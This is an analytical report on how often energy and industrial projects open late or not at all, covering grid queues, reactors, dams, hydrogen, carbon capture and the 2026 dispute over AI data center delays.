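The 13% describes requests filed under the old rules. Developers should complete a larger share of the new ones, since they have more to lose by filing a request they don't mean to use. Nobody can know yet how much larger that share will be, because projects that entered the queue in 2026 will mostly open after 2030, if they open at all. Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry group, still finds high withdrawal rates and persistent delays after developers sign agreements. Much of what left PJM's queue was never likely to open, so the drop of more than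 90% doesn't imply a collapse in future supply.

### Two starting points for a delay

Studies of large plants usually measure time from the decision to build or the start of construction, which comes much later than entry into a grid queue. This difference in starting point greatly affects the result.

The measured delay at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant in southwest England, depends heavily on which forecast it is measured from. In 2007 the head of the British arm of EDF, the French state-owned utility, said the plant would be supplying power by Christmas 2017. When EDF made its final investment decision in 2016, it expected the first reactor to start in 2025. The current date is 2030, according to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026). If EDF meets that date, the plant will be 13 years late by the 2007 forecast and 5 years late by the 2016 one. The project will have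 taken 130% longer than planned on the first count and about 55% longer on the second.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to projects at different stages. A forecaster with a list of reactors under construction should use slippage measured from a similar stage. That figure is too small for a reactor that has only been announced, because it leaves out the years lost before construction. It also doesn't account for the chance of cancellation.

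### Nuclear reactors

*Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) summarizes the latest *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey by independent analysts. From 2023 through 2025, operators in nine countries connected 16 reactors to the grid, on average 10.9 years after construction started. Without one outlier, the average is 9.1 years. The two averages imply that the outlier took about 38 years, which fits Mochovce 3 in Slovakia, where builders started in the 1980s and later paused for years.

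Green's campaigning against nuclear power matters little here because anyone can check the dates. The bigger problem is that 10.9 years is a construction time, and calculating the delay also requires the planned construction time. Couture and van de Wiel cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure that reactors begun in China from 2010 to 2020 took about 45% longer than planned on average. At that rate, a reactor with a five-year schedule would have taken a little over seven years.

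Western projects have done far worse. The two reactors at Vogtle took more than twice the estimated time, according to *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (nuclear-news, 2026). Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years and opened 12 years late (Schneider, *Stand und Perspektiven der Atomindustrie*, 2025), a 240% overrun on its original five-year schedule.

An independent monitor at Vogtle concluded that the project had never had a realistic schedule. Part of the measured delay therefore came from setting the original completion date too early. A plant built at the same speed would have a much shorter measured delay if its owners had promised a later date.

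Counts of reactors that are late while still under construction understate the problem. The 2025 edition of the status report found 22 to 26 reactors behind schedule, of which at least 14 had reported further delays, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). The Energy Mix's *'Revival' interrupted* (2025) gives the total under construction as 63, so between 35% and 41% were late. But some of the others had only just started construction. By mid-2026 the total had grown to 73, including 20 started within the previous 18 months, and few projects that new will have reported a delay.

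Supporters of nuclear power object that people judge the industry by its worst cases. ENR's *Are Nuclear Power Projects Finishing Faster Than in the 1970s and '80s?* describes a book that treats the English and French projects as outliers in a global sector that is advancing rapidly. The Chinese record partly supports this. China has 37 of the 73 reactors now under construction, and it would be a mistake to apply Flamanville's delay to them. But China's typical overrun is still 45%, even though it has the most practice building reactors, and the recent world average construction time is over nine years even without Mochovce.

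### Dams and coal plants

The standard source on dam delays is *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014), which compares the actual schedules of 245 large dams with those forecast at the decision to build. The dams were built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. Eight in ten were late. The mean schedule overrun was 44% and the median was 27%.

The mean overrun is much higher than the median because a minority of dams were extremely late. For a dam planned to take six years, the median overrun gives a total of about 7.6 years and the mean gives about 8.6. The median is a better guide to the most likely result for a single dam, while the mean is needed to add up the expected delay across many dams.

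*Dams and Development* (World Commission on Dams, 2000), an older survey of 99 dams, found a similar spread of delays but a shorter typical delay. About half the dams were at least a year late, including four that were more than ten years late. Part of the difference is that the other study counts a dam three months behind schedule as late, while this figure includes only delays of a year or more.

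The best evidence on coal plants covers how many were completed rather than how late they were. Global Energy Monitor found that one third of the plants in development in 2015 were completed. *Boom and Bust* (Shearer and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report from the same research group, found nearly the same share for the years after 2010, when developers shelved or cancelled two projects for every one they completed. In India the ratio was six to one after 2012, so a forecast based on the worldwide share would have greatly overestimated completions there.

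The completed share for coal is two and a half times the 13% for American grid queues, although both figures count projects from an early stage. One likely reason is that a developer can enter the same intended solar farm in a queue five times, while a researcher who adds a coal plant to a database from permits and news reports will usually list it once.

### The same measure across technologies

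Comparing these studies is risky because each defines delay differently. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, avoided some of this problem by applying one method to 401 projects completed in 57 countries between 1936 and 2014. They compared actual construction times with the builders' estimates.

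| Type of project | Number | Mean schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 180 | 64% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 61 | 64% |
| Thermal plants (mostly coal and gas) | 36 | 10% |
| Wind farms | 35 | 10% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 8% |
| Solar farms | 39 | about 0% |

The length of a delay depends on the original schedule as well as the percentage overrun. Couture and van de Wiel give typical building times of 3 to 12 months for onshore wind, so a 10% overrun adds at most about five weeks. A 64% overrun on a reactor with a six-year schedule adds almost four years.

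The solar result seems to conflict with EIA's record for 2017, when about a quarter of the solar capacity planned for the year did not come online on time. The two probably differ because they measure delay from different starting points. A solar farm that waits a year for a grid connection and then takes nine months to build, as planned, is on time by Sovacool's measure and a year late by EIA's. Builders of solar farms seem to estimate construction time well but are much worse at predicting when construction will start. Forecasts based on announced dates need to allow for delays before construction as well as during it, so the zero in the table is not a usable correction for a solar pipeline.

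### Flyvbjerg's database and its critics

The largest collection of this kind belongs to Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer who co-wrote the dam study. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) describes more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to software. Flyvbjerg uses past results like these to correct new estimates, a method called reference class forecasting.

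Only 8.5% of the projects met both their budget and their schedule, while 47.9% met their budget. More than four in five of the projects that kept to their budgets therefore ran late. This suggests that delay is the more common failure, although the book gives more detail on costs, including how overruns vary within each project type. More than half of nuclear projects went over budget by at least 50%, and those projects went over by 204% on average. Only 2% of solar projects went over by at least 50%.

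Critics mainly object to how Flyvbjerg selects and scores projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues said they chose the 258 transport projects in their first large study, published in 2002, because data on them were available. Well-documented projects may differ from the rest. The team argued that their results therefore understated the problem, because owners of failed projects have a reason to hide the numbers. That is plausible, but the bias could also run the other way, because troubled projects attract auditors and journalists, who document them. Outsiders can't tell which way the bias runs because most of the database is private.

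Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, also argue that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from too early a point. Owners often enlarge or redesign a project between the decision to build and the signing of a construction contract, and Flyvbjerg counts the added cost as an overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, reply that the estimate at the decision to build is the right baseline because someone relied on it. This baseline is also better for a forecaster, because whoever added the project to a list relied on an early estimate too. A delay has the same effect on next year's capacity whether bad weather or a redesign caused it.

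The complaint about selection is harder to dismiss, but it weakens the averages more than the ranking, since only a very lopsided selection could make solar look so much safer than nuclear. The agreement between Flyvbjerg and Sovacool adds little support, because their cost figures for nuclear, dams, transmission and solar are so close that the two collections may well share projects.

### Size or type of work

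Flyvbjerg attributes the ranking to modularity. Builders of a solar farm repeat the same short task thousands of times with factory-made parts, and can correct a mistake in the first row of panels before they reach the tenth. Builders of a large reactor or dam do much of the work once, on site, in an order that is hard to change. Schneider contrasts a 425-ton reactor pressure vessel with a 3-gram solar cell. Reactors come in series of one to ten, while a single factory can produce up to two billion cells a year.

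But reactors and dams are bigger than most solar and wind farms, so the ranking might only reflect size. Sovacool and Ryu (2025), in *Beyond economies of scale*, studied 662 energy projects and found that the risk of cost overruns rises sharply above about 1,560 MW. However, nearly every power plant of that size is a nuclear plant, a dam or a fossil-fuel plant, so it is difficult to separate the effect of size from that of technology.

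Small reactors have also run late. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, is building a 300-MW reactor at Darlington that was due in October 2030. In November 2026 the company said it no longer expects to meet that date, according to nuclear-news' *Ontario Power Generation (OPG) Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule* (2026). It blamed the delay on the supplier's unfinished engineering for a first-of-a-kind design, and won't have a new estimate until about the middle of 2027. Argentina's CAREM reactor was a tenth of that size, and its developers abandoned it after ten years of construction. The industry calls these reactors "modular", but nobody has yet built enough of them for repetition to reduce delays.

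A large coal or gas plant can match a reactor in capacity, yet the average overrun in Sovacool's sample was 10% for thermal plants and 64% for reactors. Thermal plants are less modular than solar farms, but their builders buy standard turbines and have built many similar plants before.

Larger projects take somewhat longer, partly because of regulation. In the American queues, the median time from request to agreement is 12 months for projects under 5 MW, 18 months for those from 5 to 20 MW, and about 30 months above that, however large the project. A slower official procedure begins at 20 MW. The full time to operation keeps rising with size, from 49 months for projects of 100 to 200 MW to 56 months for larger ones, so big projects also seem to take longer to finance or build.

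Reactors of the same size and design can take very different amounts of time to build. Flamanville 3 in France and Olkiluoto 3 in Finland use the European Pressurized Reactor, a French-German design of about 1,600 MW, and took 17 and 18 years. Chinese builders started a reactor of the same design at Taishan in 2009 and had it operating in 2018, years behind schedule but in about half the time. They had been building reactors continuously, while France and Finland had not started one for many years.

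The type of project therefore explains more of the delay than its size does, and the builders' recent experience explains much of the rest. Before using an average from any of these studies, a forecaster should check how many plants of the same design the same builders have finished recently. A 300-MW solar farm and a 300-MW first-of-a-kind reactor add the same capacity to a pipeline, but the solar farm can start selling power when its first rows are complete, while the reactor supplies nothing until the whole plant is ready.

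## The record of hydrogen, carbon capture and new factories

Developers of green hydrogen plants have met very few of their announced dates. They had announced 4.3 GW of electrolysers, which use renewable electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, for 2023, but only 0.3 GW started operating that year. From the type of work alone, one might have expected longer delays than for solar farms and shorter ones than for nuclear reactors, because factories can mass-produce the electrolyser's cell stacks but engineers have to adapt much of the surrounding plant to the site.

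### Following 190 hydrogen projects

Those figures come from Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*. They used the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions of the IEA's database of hydrogen projects. Each project keeps its reference number from one edition to the next, so matching projects takes much less work than it does for American power plants. They kept every entry that had a start year, a stage and a capacity, and found 190 projects with a start date in 2023. Capacity here means the electricity an electrolyser can draw, not the hydrogen it makes.

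They also checked 524 entries by hand, covering at least 90% of the capacity due in 2022 or 2023, and looked up what happened to every project that the October 2023 edition still listed for 2023. Where a plant ran below its nameplate capacity, they counted the lower figure, as with Sinopec's Kuqa project in China, the world's largest green hydrogen plant.

| Year due | Date of the list | Planned (GW) | On time | Delayed | Vanished | Realisation ratio |
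|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 3.2 | 2% | 42% | 56% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2022 | 1.6 | 4% | 71% | 25% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2021 | 4.3 | about 0% | 86% | 14% | 7% |
| 2023 | 2022 | 2.6 | 3% | 76% | 21% | 12% |

The rows for 2022 come from Odenweller and Ueckerdt's 2024 preprint of the same title, which tracked 137 projects using unchecked data from the database. The published version, which uses checked data, gives a realisation ratio of 6% for 2022.

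The 7% is a realisation ratio. News reports often misquote it as the share of projects that opened on time, but the 0.3 GW includes plants that the 2021 list had left out or given a different date. Almost nothing that the 2021 list dated to 2023 opened that year. Even the 2022 list had the right date for less than 0.1 GW, about a quarter of the capacity that opened.

"Vanished" means that a project appeared in one edition and was missing from a later one. Most of these projects are probably dead, but an entry can disappear for other reasons. "Delayed" means only that the project had a later date, so the 86% doesn't measure how much developers will eventually build. The split between the two outcomes varies a lot from year to year, partly because a single large project can move it by many percentage points. The on-time share was tiny in all four rows.

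### Financed projects

Hydrogen projects with a final investment decision were more likely to open on time than those without one, but most of their planned capacity still missed its date. Of the capacity on the 2021 list that was due in 2022 and already financed or under construction, developers finished 15% on time, according to the preprint. The published figure for the equivalent capacity on the 2022 list, due in 2023, is 8%. None of the projects listed without an investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on time in 2023.

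By comparison, American power plant developers started 78% of the capacity planned for 2017 on schedule, counting projects at every stage. A forecaster who counted only the financed hydrogen projects on the 2022 list would still have predicted about 1.2 GW for 2023, four times the capacity that opened.

Asian projects did better than the world average, and European projects did worse. No Australian project due in 2023 opened on time.

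Odenweller and Ueckerdt did not search for plants missing from the database, so they may have undercounted what opened. Any undercount is limited, though, because the world's total electrolyser capacity passed 4 GW only in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026). Developers had once planned to add about that much in 2023 alone.

### Fast growth from a small base

Ueckerdt has since published newer figures in *Hydrogen project evaluation*, from the Austrian university IT:U. He reports that developers delivered 0.5 GW, or 4%, of the 12.5 GW they had announced a year earlier. He doesn't name the year, but it is probably 2024, since the 2023 list had more than 12 GW due then. Nearly 5 GW of that was already financed or under construction. Even if all the delivered capacity came from this group, only about 10% of the group's capacity was on time.

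Over the same five years in which developers missed nearly all their dates, electrolyser capacity grew by more than 50% a year. The two facts are compatible because they compare the additions with different things. The realisation ratio divides them by what developers planned, and the growth rate divides them by what already exists:

Growth rate = realisation ratio × planned additions ÷ existing capacity.

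About 0.92 GW was operating at the end of 2023. Developers delivered only 4% of the planned 12.5 GW, or 0.5 GW, but this increased capacity by 54%. If they had delivered everything, capacity would have grown to almost 15 times its size in a single year. In the United States, by contrast, solar developers built more than 80% of the capacity planned for 2025, but this increased existing capacity by only about 22%.

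IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2025* (2025) fairly answers bad headlines about a stalled industry by pointing to how quickly electrolyser projects are growing in scale. Growth has since sped up, with capacity doubling in 2025, but that doesn't make the announced dates any more useful. In the 2023 list, developers had announced 422 GW for completion by 2030. The industry would have had to grow by about 140% a year for seven years to build it all.

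### The wave

The capacity planned for a given year tends to rise while that year is distant and then fall sharply as it approaches, a pattern Ueckerdt calls wave-like. Planned additions for 2023 fell from 4.3 GW on the 2021 list to 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1.0 GW in October 2023, and ended at 0.3 GW. Each percentage drop was larger than the last (40%, 61% and 70%).

The pipeline of hydrogen projects announced for 2030 grew at first and has since shrunk. Announced electrolyser capacity for that year rose from 161 GW on the 2021 list to 422 GW on the 2023 list. Potential production from announced projects, which also includes hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture, then fell from 49 million tonnes a year in the IEA's 2024 review to 37 million in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine. In 2026 it fell to 27 million.

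Much of the collapse occurs when projects run out of time to build. A developer can list a plant for 2030 without spending much, and nobody can prove the date impossible until then. The IEA estimates that more than 100 GW of announced electrolysers will be unable to operate by 2030 unless their owners commit the money before the end of 2027. A forecaster can therefore expect a lot of capacity to drop out of the 2030 total about three years beforehand, without knowing which projects will go.

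Delays also inflate the capacity listed for later years, and the increase can easily be mistaken for the start of a boom. The October 2023 list showed 1.0 GW for 2023 and more than 12 GW for 2024. Part of that increase came from projects delayed from earlier years, and most of the rest came from projects whose developers had not yet had to commit or postpone.

By contrast, the American solar capacity planned for 2025 rose as the year approached, because developers can propose and build a solar farm quickly enough to join the list late. Early lists of solar farms therefore omit many projects that developers will build, so they need a different correction from early lists of hydrogen plants, which include many projects that will never be built.

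### Carbon capture

Carbon capture has a longer history, so researchers can count how many projects developers finished. These plants separate carbon dioxide from the gases of a power station or factory so that operators can store it underground. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, used industry reports, old project databases and web searches to collect commercial projects designed to capture at least 100,000 tonnes a year. Of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2017, 88% failed. The world can now capture about 40 million tonnes a year, compared with about 270 million if developers had built everything in the first big wave of plans.

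The implied completion share of 12% for carbon capture is close to the 13% for American grid queues, but it is more discouraging because the queues contain many duplicate requests, whereas most of the failed carbon capture projects were probably plants that somebody hoped to build. The 12% is also not comparable with the 7% for hydrogen, which counts a plant that opens a year late as a miss.

Completion rates also vary widely between uses of the same technology. *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) covers 149 projects worldwide that were due to operate by 2020 and planned to store carbon dioxide. Developers had ended or indefinitely suspended more than 100 of them. They had carried out over 70% of the proposals at natural gas processing plants and about 60% of those at other industrial sites, but had built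 only about 10% of the proposed capacity in the power sector. Gas processors have to remove carbon dioxide before they can sell the gas, so they had been using the equipment for decades.

To find out which features predicted success, Abdulla and colleagues studied the 39 American projects with enough documentation. Two people independently scored each project on 12 features, such as its cost, the maturity of its equipment and the opposition it faced. The team ranked the features with a linear regression, with a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and by asking 14 experts. Three features mattered in all the rankings.

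- **Capital cost.** Developers completed none of the 14 most expensive projects with carbon capture. They abandoned 13, and the owner of the other, the Kemper plant in Mississippi, ran it as an ordinary gas plant.
- **Technological readiness.** Projects did better with equipment that others had already used at scale. Kemper had relied on a new way of turning coal into gas.
- **Credible revenue.** Of the 15 successful industrial projects, 11 had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide to oil companies, which inject it into old fields to push out more oil.

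In the regression, successful projects relied less on incentives than failed ones did, although the experts thought the credibility of incentives was the most important feature. Governments tend to give the most help to expensive, prominent projects with new technology, which would be likely to fail anyway, and they may withdraw that help during the years it takes to build. Promised jobs were also associated with failure, because the projects that promised the most jobs were usually the largest.

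Twelve features are a lot to test on 39 projects, especially when the most expensive plants also tended to have the newest technology and the most public money. The ranking is therefore more reliable as a checklist than as a formula. The sample is also unsuitable for estimating the failure rate. Developers built 20 of its 39 projects, a much higher share than in the worldwide list, perhaps because successful projects leave better records.

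### Factories and mines

Good records of delay are hard to find for battery plants, chip factories and mines. Companies announce many of these projects, but average construction times and totals of announced investment don't show how late the projects were.

A factory can open long before it reaches full output. The IEA expected Stegra's hydrogen-based steel plant in Sweden and Yara's Dutch fertiliser plant with carbon capture to start up in 2026 but to produce only small amounts of low-emissions hydrogen until 2027. A production forecast that assumed full output from opening would be too high for 2026 even if both plants opened on time. The project list should therefore record separate dates for opening and full output, and the forecaster should score the two separately.

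The other problem is a lack of customers. Manufacturers built more electrolyser factories than the market needed, and the hydrogen plants that were supposed to buy from them are delayed or cancelled. In China, some manufacturers now offer electrolysers for less than they cost to make. A forecast based on total factory capacity would have greatly overstated how many electrolysers developers would install.

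Until someone measures the delays, a forecaster has little basis for applying hydrogen's 7% to a battery plant. It would be more sensible to judge the plant by the criteria that distinguished good carbon capture projects from bad ones. A battery plant that copies a working factory and has a binding contract with a carmaker has more in common with a gas processing plant than with Kemper. A mine with no railway to its site should probably be discounted more than one beside an existing line. These criteria help a forecaster judge which projects are riskier, but not what percentage to apply.

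### What the weak projects have in common

Hydrogen and carbon capture projects often lack a committed buyer. According to the IEA, buyers signed agreements for about 1.7 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen in 2025, but firm contracts backed only around 20% of that. *Green hydrogen* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2025) attributes the shortfall mainly to low willingness to pay for an expensive product. Buyers also take a risk, since a steelmaker that rebuilds its works to use hydrogen can't easily go back. It therefore wants a secure supply first, while the hydrogen developer wants a secure customer before building.

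Most of the projects also need public money. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimated that all the hydrogen plants announced for completion by 2030 would need $1.3 trillion in subsidies (range $0.8 trillion to $2.6 trillion) if governments put no price on carbon. Governments had announced about $0.3 trillion, enough to support 61 GW of the 422 GW. Such estimates depend heavily on assumed costs, but more favourable assumptions would not close the gap without a carbon price. Developers may also announce a plant partly to attract a subsidy.

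A first-of-a-kind plant may also be delayed by another first-of-a-kind project that it depends on. Three large plants under construction in the Netherlands were due to start supplying hydrogen to refineries in Rotterdam in 2026. Their owners have postponed them to the second half of 2027 because the shared system for carrying away the carbon dioxide is late. Treating the three as independent would understate the chance that they all slip.

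### Will the failure rates last?

Supporters of carbon capture can reasonably argue that the past failure rate is too pessimistic. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, points out in *Carbon capture and storage* (2024) that policies to promote the technology are newer than the technology. The mix of projects has also changed and now includes fewer power stations. When Kazlou and colleagues applied each sector's past failure rate to the current mix, the average fell from 88% to 76%. They assumed a rate of 88% for new uses with fewer than five past projects, so the adjusted figure is partly a guess.

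They also tried a failure rate of 45%, the rate for planned US nuclear plants during a wave of cancellations from 1972 to 1982. If developers completed every plan known in 2022, the world could capture 340 million tonnes a year by 2030. That total would fall to about 70 million if 88% of new capacity failed, about 110 million if 76% failed, and about 200 million if 45% failed.

However, the nuclear case is an odd model for an industry that improves with age, because the failure rate of American reactor projects rose as the technology matured. Utilities had been building reactors for years before the first of these cancellations, in 1972. Natural gas processing is better evidence that experience helps, but those plants had a use for the equipment from the beginning. Among other young technologies, 66% of the capacity planned for concentrated solar power and similar technologies went unbuilt,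 as did more than 90% of that planned for floating offshore wind, according to the supplement to *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*. Some of those plans may just have needed more time.

Hydrogen's realisation ratio did not improve from year to year. It was 6% for 2022, 7% for 2023 and 4% for the next year of data, probably 2024. Three years is a short record, and the pandemic, the European energy crisis and higher interest rates hurt the earlier projects, but a forecaster would need a specific reason to predict a recovery.

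Developers are dropping planned projects. Between the 2025 and 2026 reviews, the 2030 pipeline shrank from 37 million to 27 million tonnes a year, while production from plants that were operating or had committed funding rose by 3% to 4.3 million. The committed share therefore rose from about 11% to 16%, mostly because other projects were dropped. A larger share of the remaining list should be completed than of the old one, even if developers are no better at building. Applying an old failure rate to the new list would discount for many of the same failures twice.

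The next test comes at the end of 2026. In June 2026, the IEA counted more than 2.5 GW of electrolysers under construction and due to start this year. If developers finish even half of that on time, the on-time share for plants under construction will be several times the 8% recorded for 2023. But a few big European projects account for most of the growth expected this year, so a single postponement could change the result.

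## AI data centers: the dispute over how much is late

In 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the data centers planned for that year in the United States would be late or cancelled. The number came from Sightline Climate, a market research company, which had estimated only that 30% to 50% of the capacity due worldwide would not be ready by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis, another research company, replied that the claim was wrong and that its own forecast for 2026 had barely changed. The two companies disagree less than they seem to, because Sightline starts from the dates developers announce, while SemiAnalysis starts from dates it has already pushed back.

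### Sightline's estimate

Sightline Climate (2026) counted 777 data centers of more than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. In February, only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and developers had only announced the other 11 GW. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW were not finished by the end of the year, 8 to 11 GW would be finished on time.

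That estimate is more optimistic than the construction figure suggests. A large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a site with no construction in February should miss December. If only the 5 GW under construction opened, 69% of the capacity would be late. To reach even 8 GW, developers would have to finish 3 GW at sites where Sightline had seen no work. Sightline thought this would take a dramatic acceleration, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The estimate makes more sense if some of those sites were further along than Sightline could see.

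Sightline based its forecast partly on delays in 2025. It says that 26% of the capacity expected that year was delayed, and that another 10% of projects had their dates pushed back. Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed Sightline analyst Olivia Wang, and Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) both give the 26% as a share of 110 projects. If so, the share of capacity could be quite different.

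If both percentages refer to the same 110 projects, and projects with moved dates count as late, 36% were late and 64% were on time. For American power plants in 2017, 78% of capacity was on time. The estimate of 30% to 50% late for 2026 is therefore close to the previous year's 36%, with some allowance for worse conditions. To justify the allowance, Wang argues that developers planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment, and still struggled to finish them on time.

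*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that a company called Currence had found 777 projects, with 190 GW announced, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. These are the same numbers Sightline had published earlier. Currence is Sightline's new name, which its founders announced in June in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!* The July report therefore does not independently confirm the earlier estimate. Its construction figure was also already five months old, which is a long time for a forecast that ends in December.

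### SynMax's satellite images

SynMax, the energy data company that also analyzes EIA's power plant list, found that about 40% of the American AI data center projects due in 2026 were likely to miss their dates by more than three months. The Financial Times reported the finding in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). SynMax uses satellite images to check whether builders have cleared the land and laid foundations, then compares the images with permits, company statements and interviews.

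Some of those projects could still open before the end of 2026, so the 40% isn't a forecast of missing capacity. The result also depends on how much of a campus was originally due. One of SynMax's examples was a ten-building, 1.4-GW campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Tom's Hardware reported that it was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle said work was on schedule.

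Texas building records help explain the disagreement. They list construction of the ninth and tenth buildings as ending in April and May 2028, according to Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centers. Epoch adds six months for installing and testing equipment. On those dates, nobody could have expected the full 1.4 GW in 2026. If only the first building was due that year, the capacity at risk was about 140 MW, a tenth of the campus total.

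SynMax's totals show how much the estimate of late capacity depends on the starting list of projects. In April, SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reported that nearly 600 American projects, totaling more than 30 GW, had once been scheduled to open in 2026, and that about 200 projects, totaling 10 GW, were likely to open that year. By July, SynMax's *2026 won't deliver 21 GW of data centers* (2026) put the likely total at 14 to 16 GW.

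| Forecast | What it covers | Due in 2026 | Expected to open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | Sites above 50 MW announced since 2024, worldwide | 16 GW | 8 to 11 GW | 50% to 70% |
| SynMax, April | United States | over 30 GW | about 10 GW | about a third |
| SynMax, July | United States | 21 GW (a figure from headlines) | 14 to 16 GW | 67% to 76% |

SynMax said it had been making its July forecast since January. That seems inconsistent with the 10 GW in its April report, unless the two figures measure different things. Without its denominator, a share from this table could describe either a mild shortfall or a collapse.

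### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) presented SemiAnalysis's case in June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They accept that many projects are late, and describe several in detail, but they object to using Sightline's list to measure the whole industry.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's list leans toward large, speculative projects from inexperienced developers. One example is Data City, a planned 5-GW campus that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. They found no news of it since the announcement and no sign of work in satellite images. Another is Cloudburst, a 1.2-GW campus in Texas. Its developer promised only 50 MW for 2026, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW as due that year. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't say whose estimates these were, but a 1.15-GW overcount would equal about 7% of the 16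 GW on Sightline's list.

Sightline's own analyst, Wang, partly agrees, and told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. But established companies are late too. QTS, a large developer that publishes the status of its projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, although QTS had committed to opening it by the end of 2025.

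Oracle's campus in New Mexico is a more serious case. The public schedule had it operating in the fourth quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, after problems with air permits and a gas pipeline. In June, Oracle still told investors it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that the whole site will be complete in 2028. So a forecast from a list of well-funded projects would still need a discount, though probably a smaller one than Sightline's.

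The complaint that Sightline undercounts construction holds up better. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use. Their evidence is private, but Epoch's public data also support the complaint. Five American campuses added roughly 3.5 GW, including power for cooling, between February and November 2026, and nearly all of that must have been under construction in February. Sightline's count would leave only another 1.5 GW for every other large data center in the world due in 2026, which is hard to believe.

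Sightline's count of what opened in 2025 also looks low. It found nearly 6 GW worldwide, while SynMax found about 11 GW in the United States alone. Part of the gap is probably because Sightline's list starts with projects announced in 2024. Construction began earlier on some campuses, including Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (2022) and Microsoft's in Fayetteville, Georgia (2023).

The third argument, that SemiAnalysis's forecast has hardly changed, is the weakest. Over six months, its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for data centers that other companies build and rent out changed by less than 5%. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and nobody can check this one until 2026 ends. The total can also stay the same while the schedules of individual sites change.

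SemiAnalysis had also removed most of the doubtful capacity beforehand. It regards a project as past the riskiest stage only when the developer has at least two of the following: land, a power source and approved permits. It places most early-stage projects in 2028 or later, so when one of them misses an announced 2026 date, Sightline's late share rises without any change to SemiAnalysis's forecast. The 1% is therefore useful to a customer who has SemiAnalysis's list, but not to someone correcting a total compiled from press releases.

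All three companies have a commercial reason to show that free or rival figures are unreliable. Sightline launched a paid data center product when it became Currence, SynMax sells access to its Vulcan platform, and SemiAnalysis sells the model it defends. More importantly, none of these totals comes with a public list of projects and dates that outsiders could score.

### How "late" became "cancelled"

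The wording began to change on February 24, the day Sightline published. Hiar (2026) wrote that day in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the data centers due in 2026 would be late or might never be built. Axios reported the same day that Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects, about 1% of the 777 on the list.

News outlets then applied the global figure to the United States. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the article reported that roughly 12 GW was due in the United States in 2026 and 5 GW was under construction, and within days other outlets turned this into reports that half of all data centers had been cancelled. A week later, webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) applied the global 30% to 50%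 to large American sites and described them as "delayed or canceled". It also reported that 16 GW was not under construction, but that was Sightline's total for the year, and the correct figure was 11 GW.

By October even the year was missing from the claim. The headline of WSOC TV's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) was that nearly half of all planned projects were delayed or cancelled. A reader who applied that share to the full 190 GW might assume that 95 GW would never be built. Sightline had forecast that 5 to 8 GW would not open by one particular December, and it expected most late projects to open eventually.

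Many of the 777 projects may still fail. In June, Zou and Taylor wrote that about half of all announced American capacity will never be built. The nine cancellations so far are weak evidence against that forecast, because it covers many years and cancellations build up slowly. The forecast is separate from the claim about 2026, though the similar percentages make the two easy to confuse.

### Site power and computing-equipment power

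Sources also measure the size of a data center in different ways. Its IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, including servers and networking. Its total site power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts one to the other as follows:

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE.

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio between the two capacities. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site.

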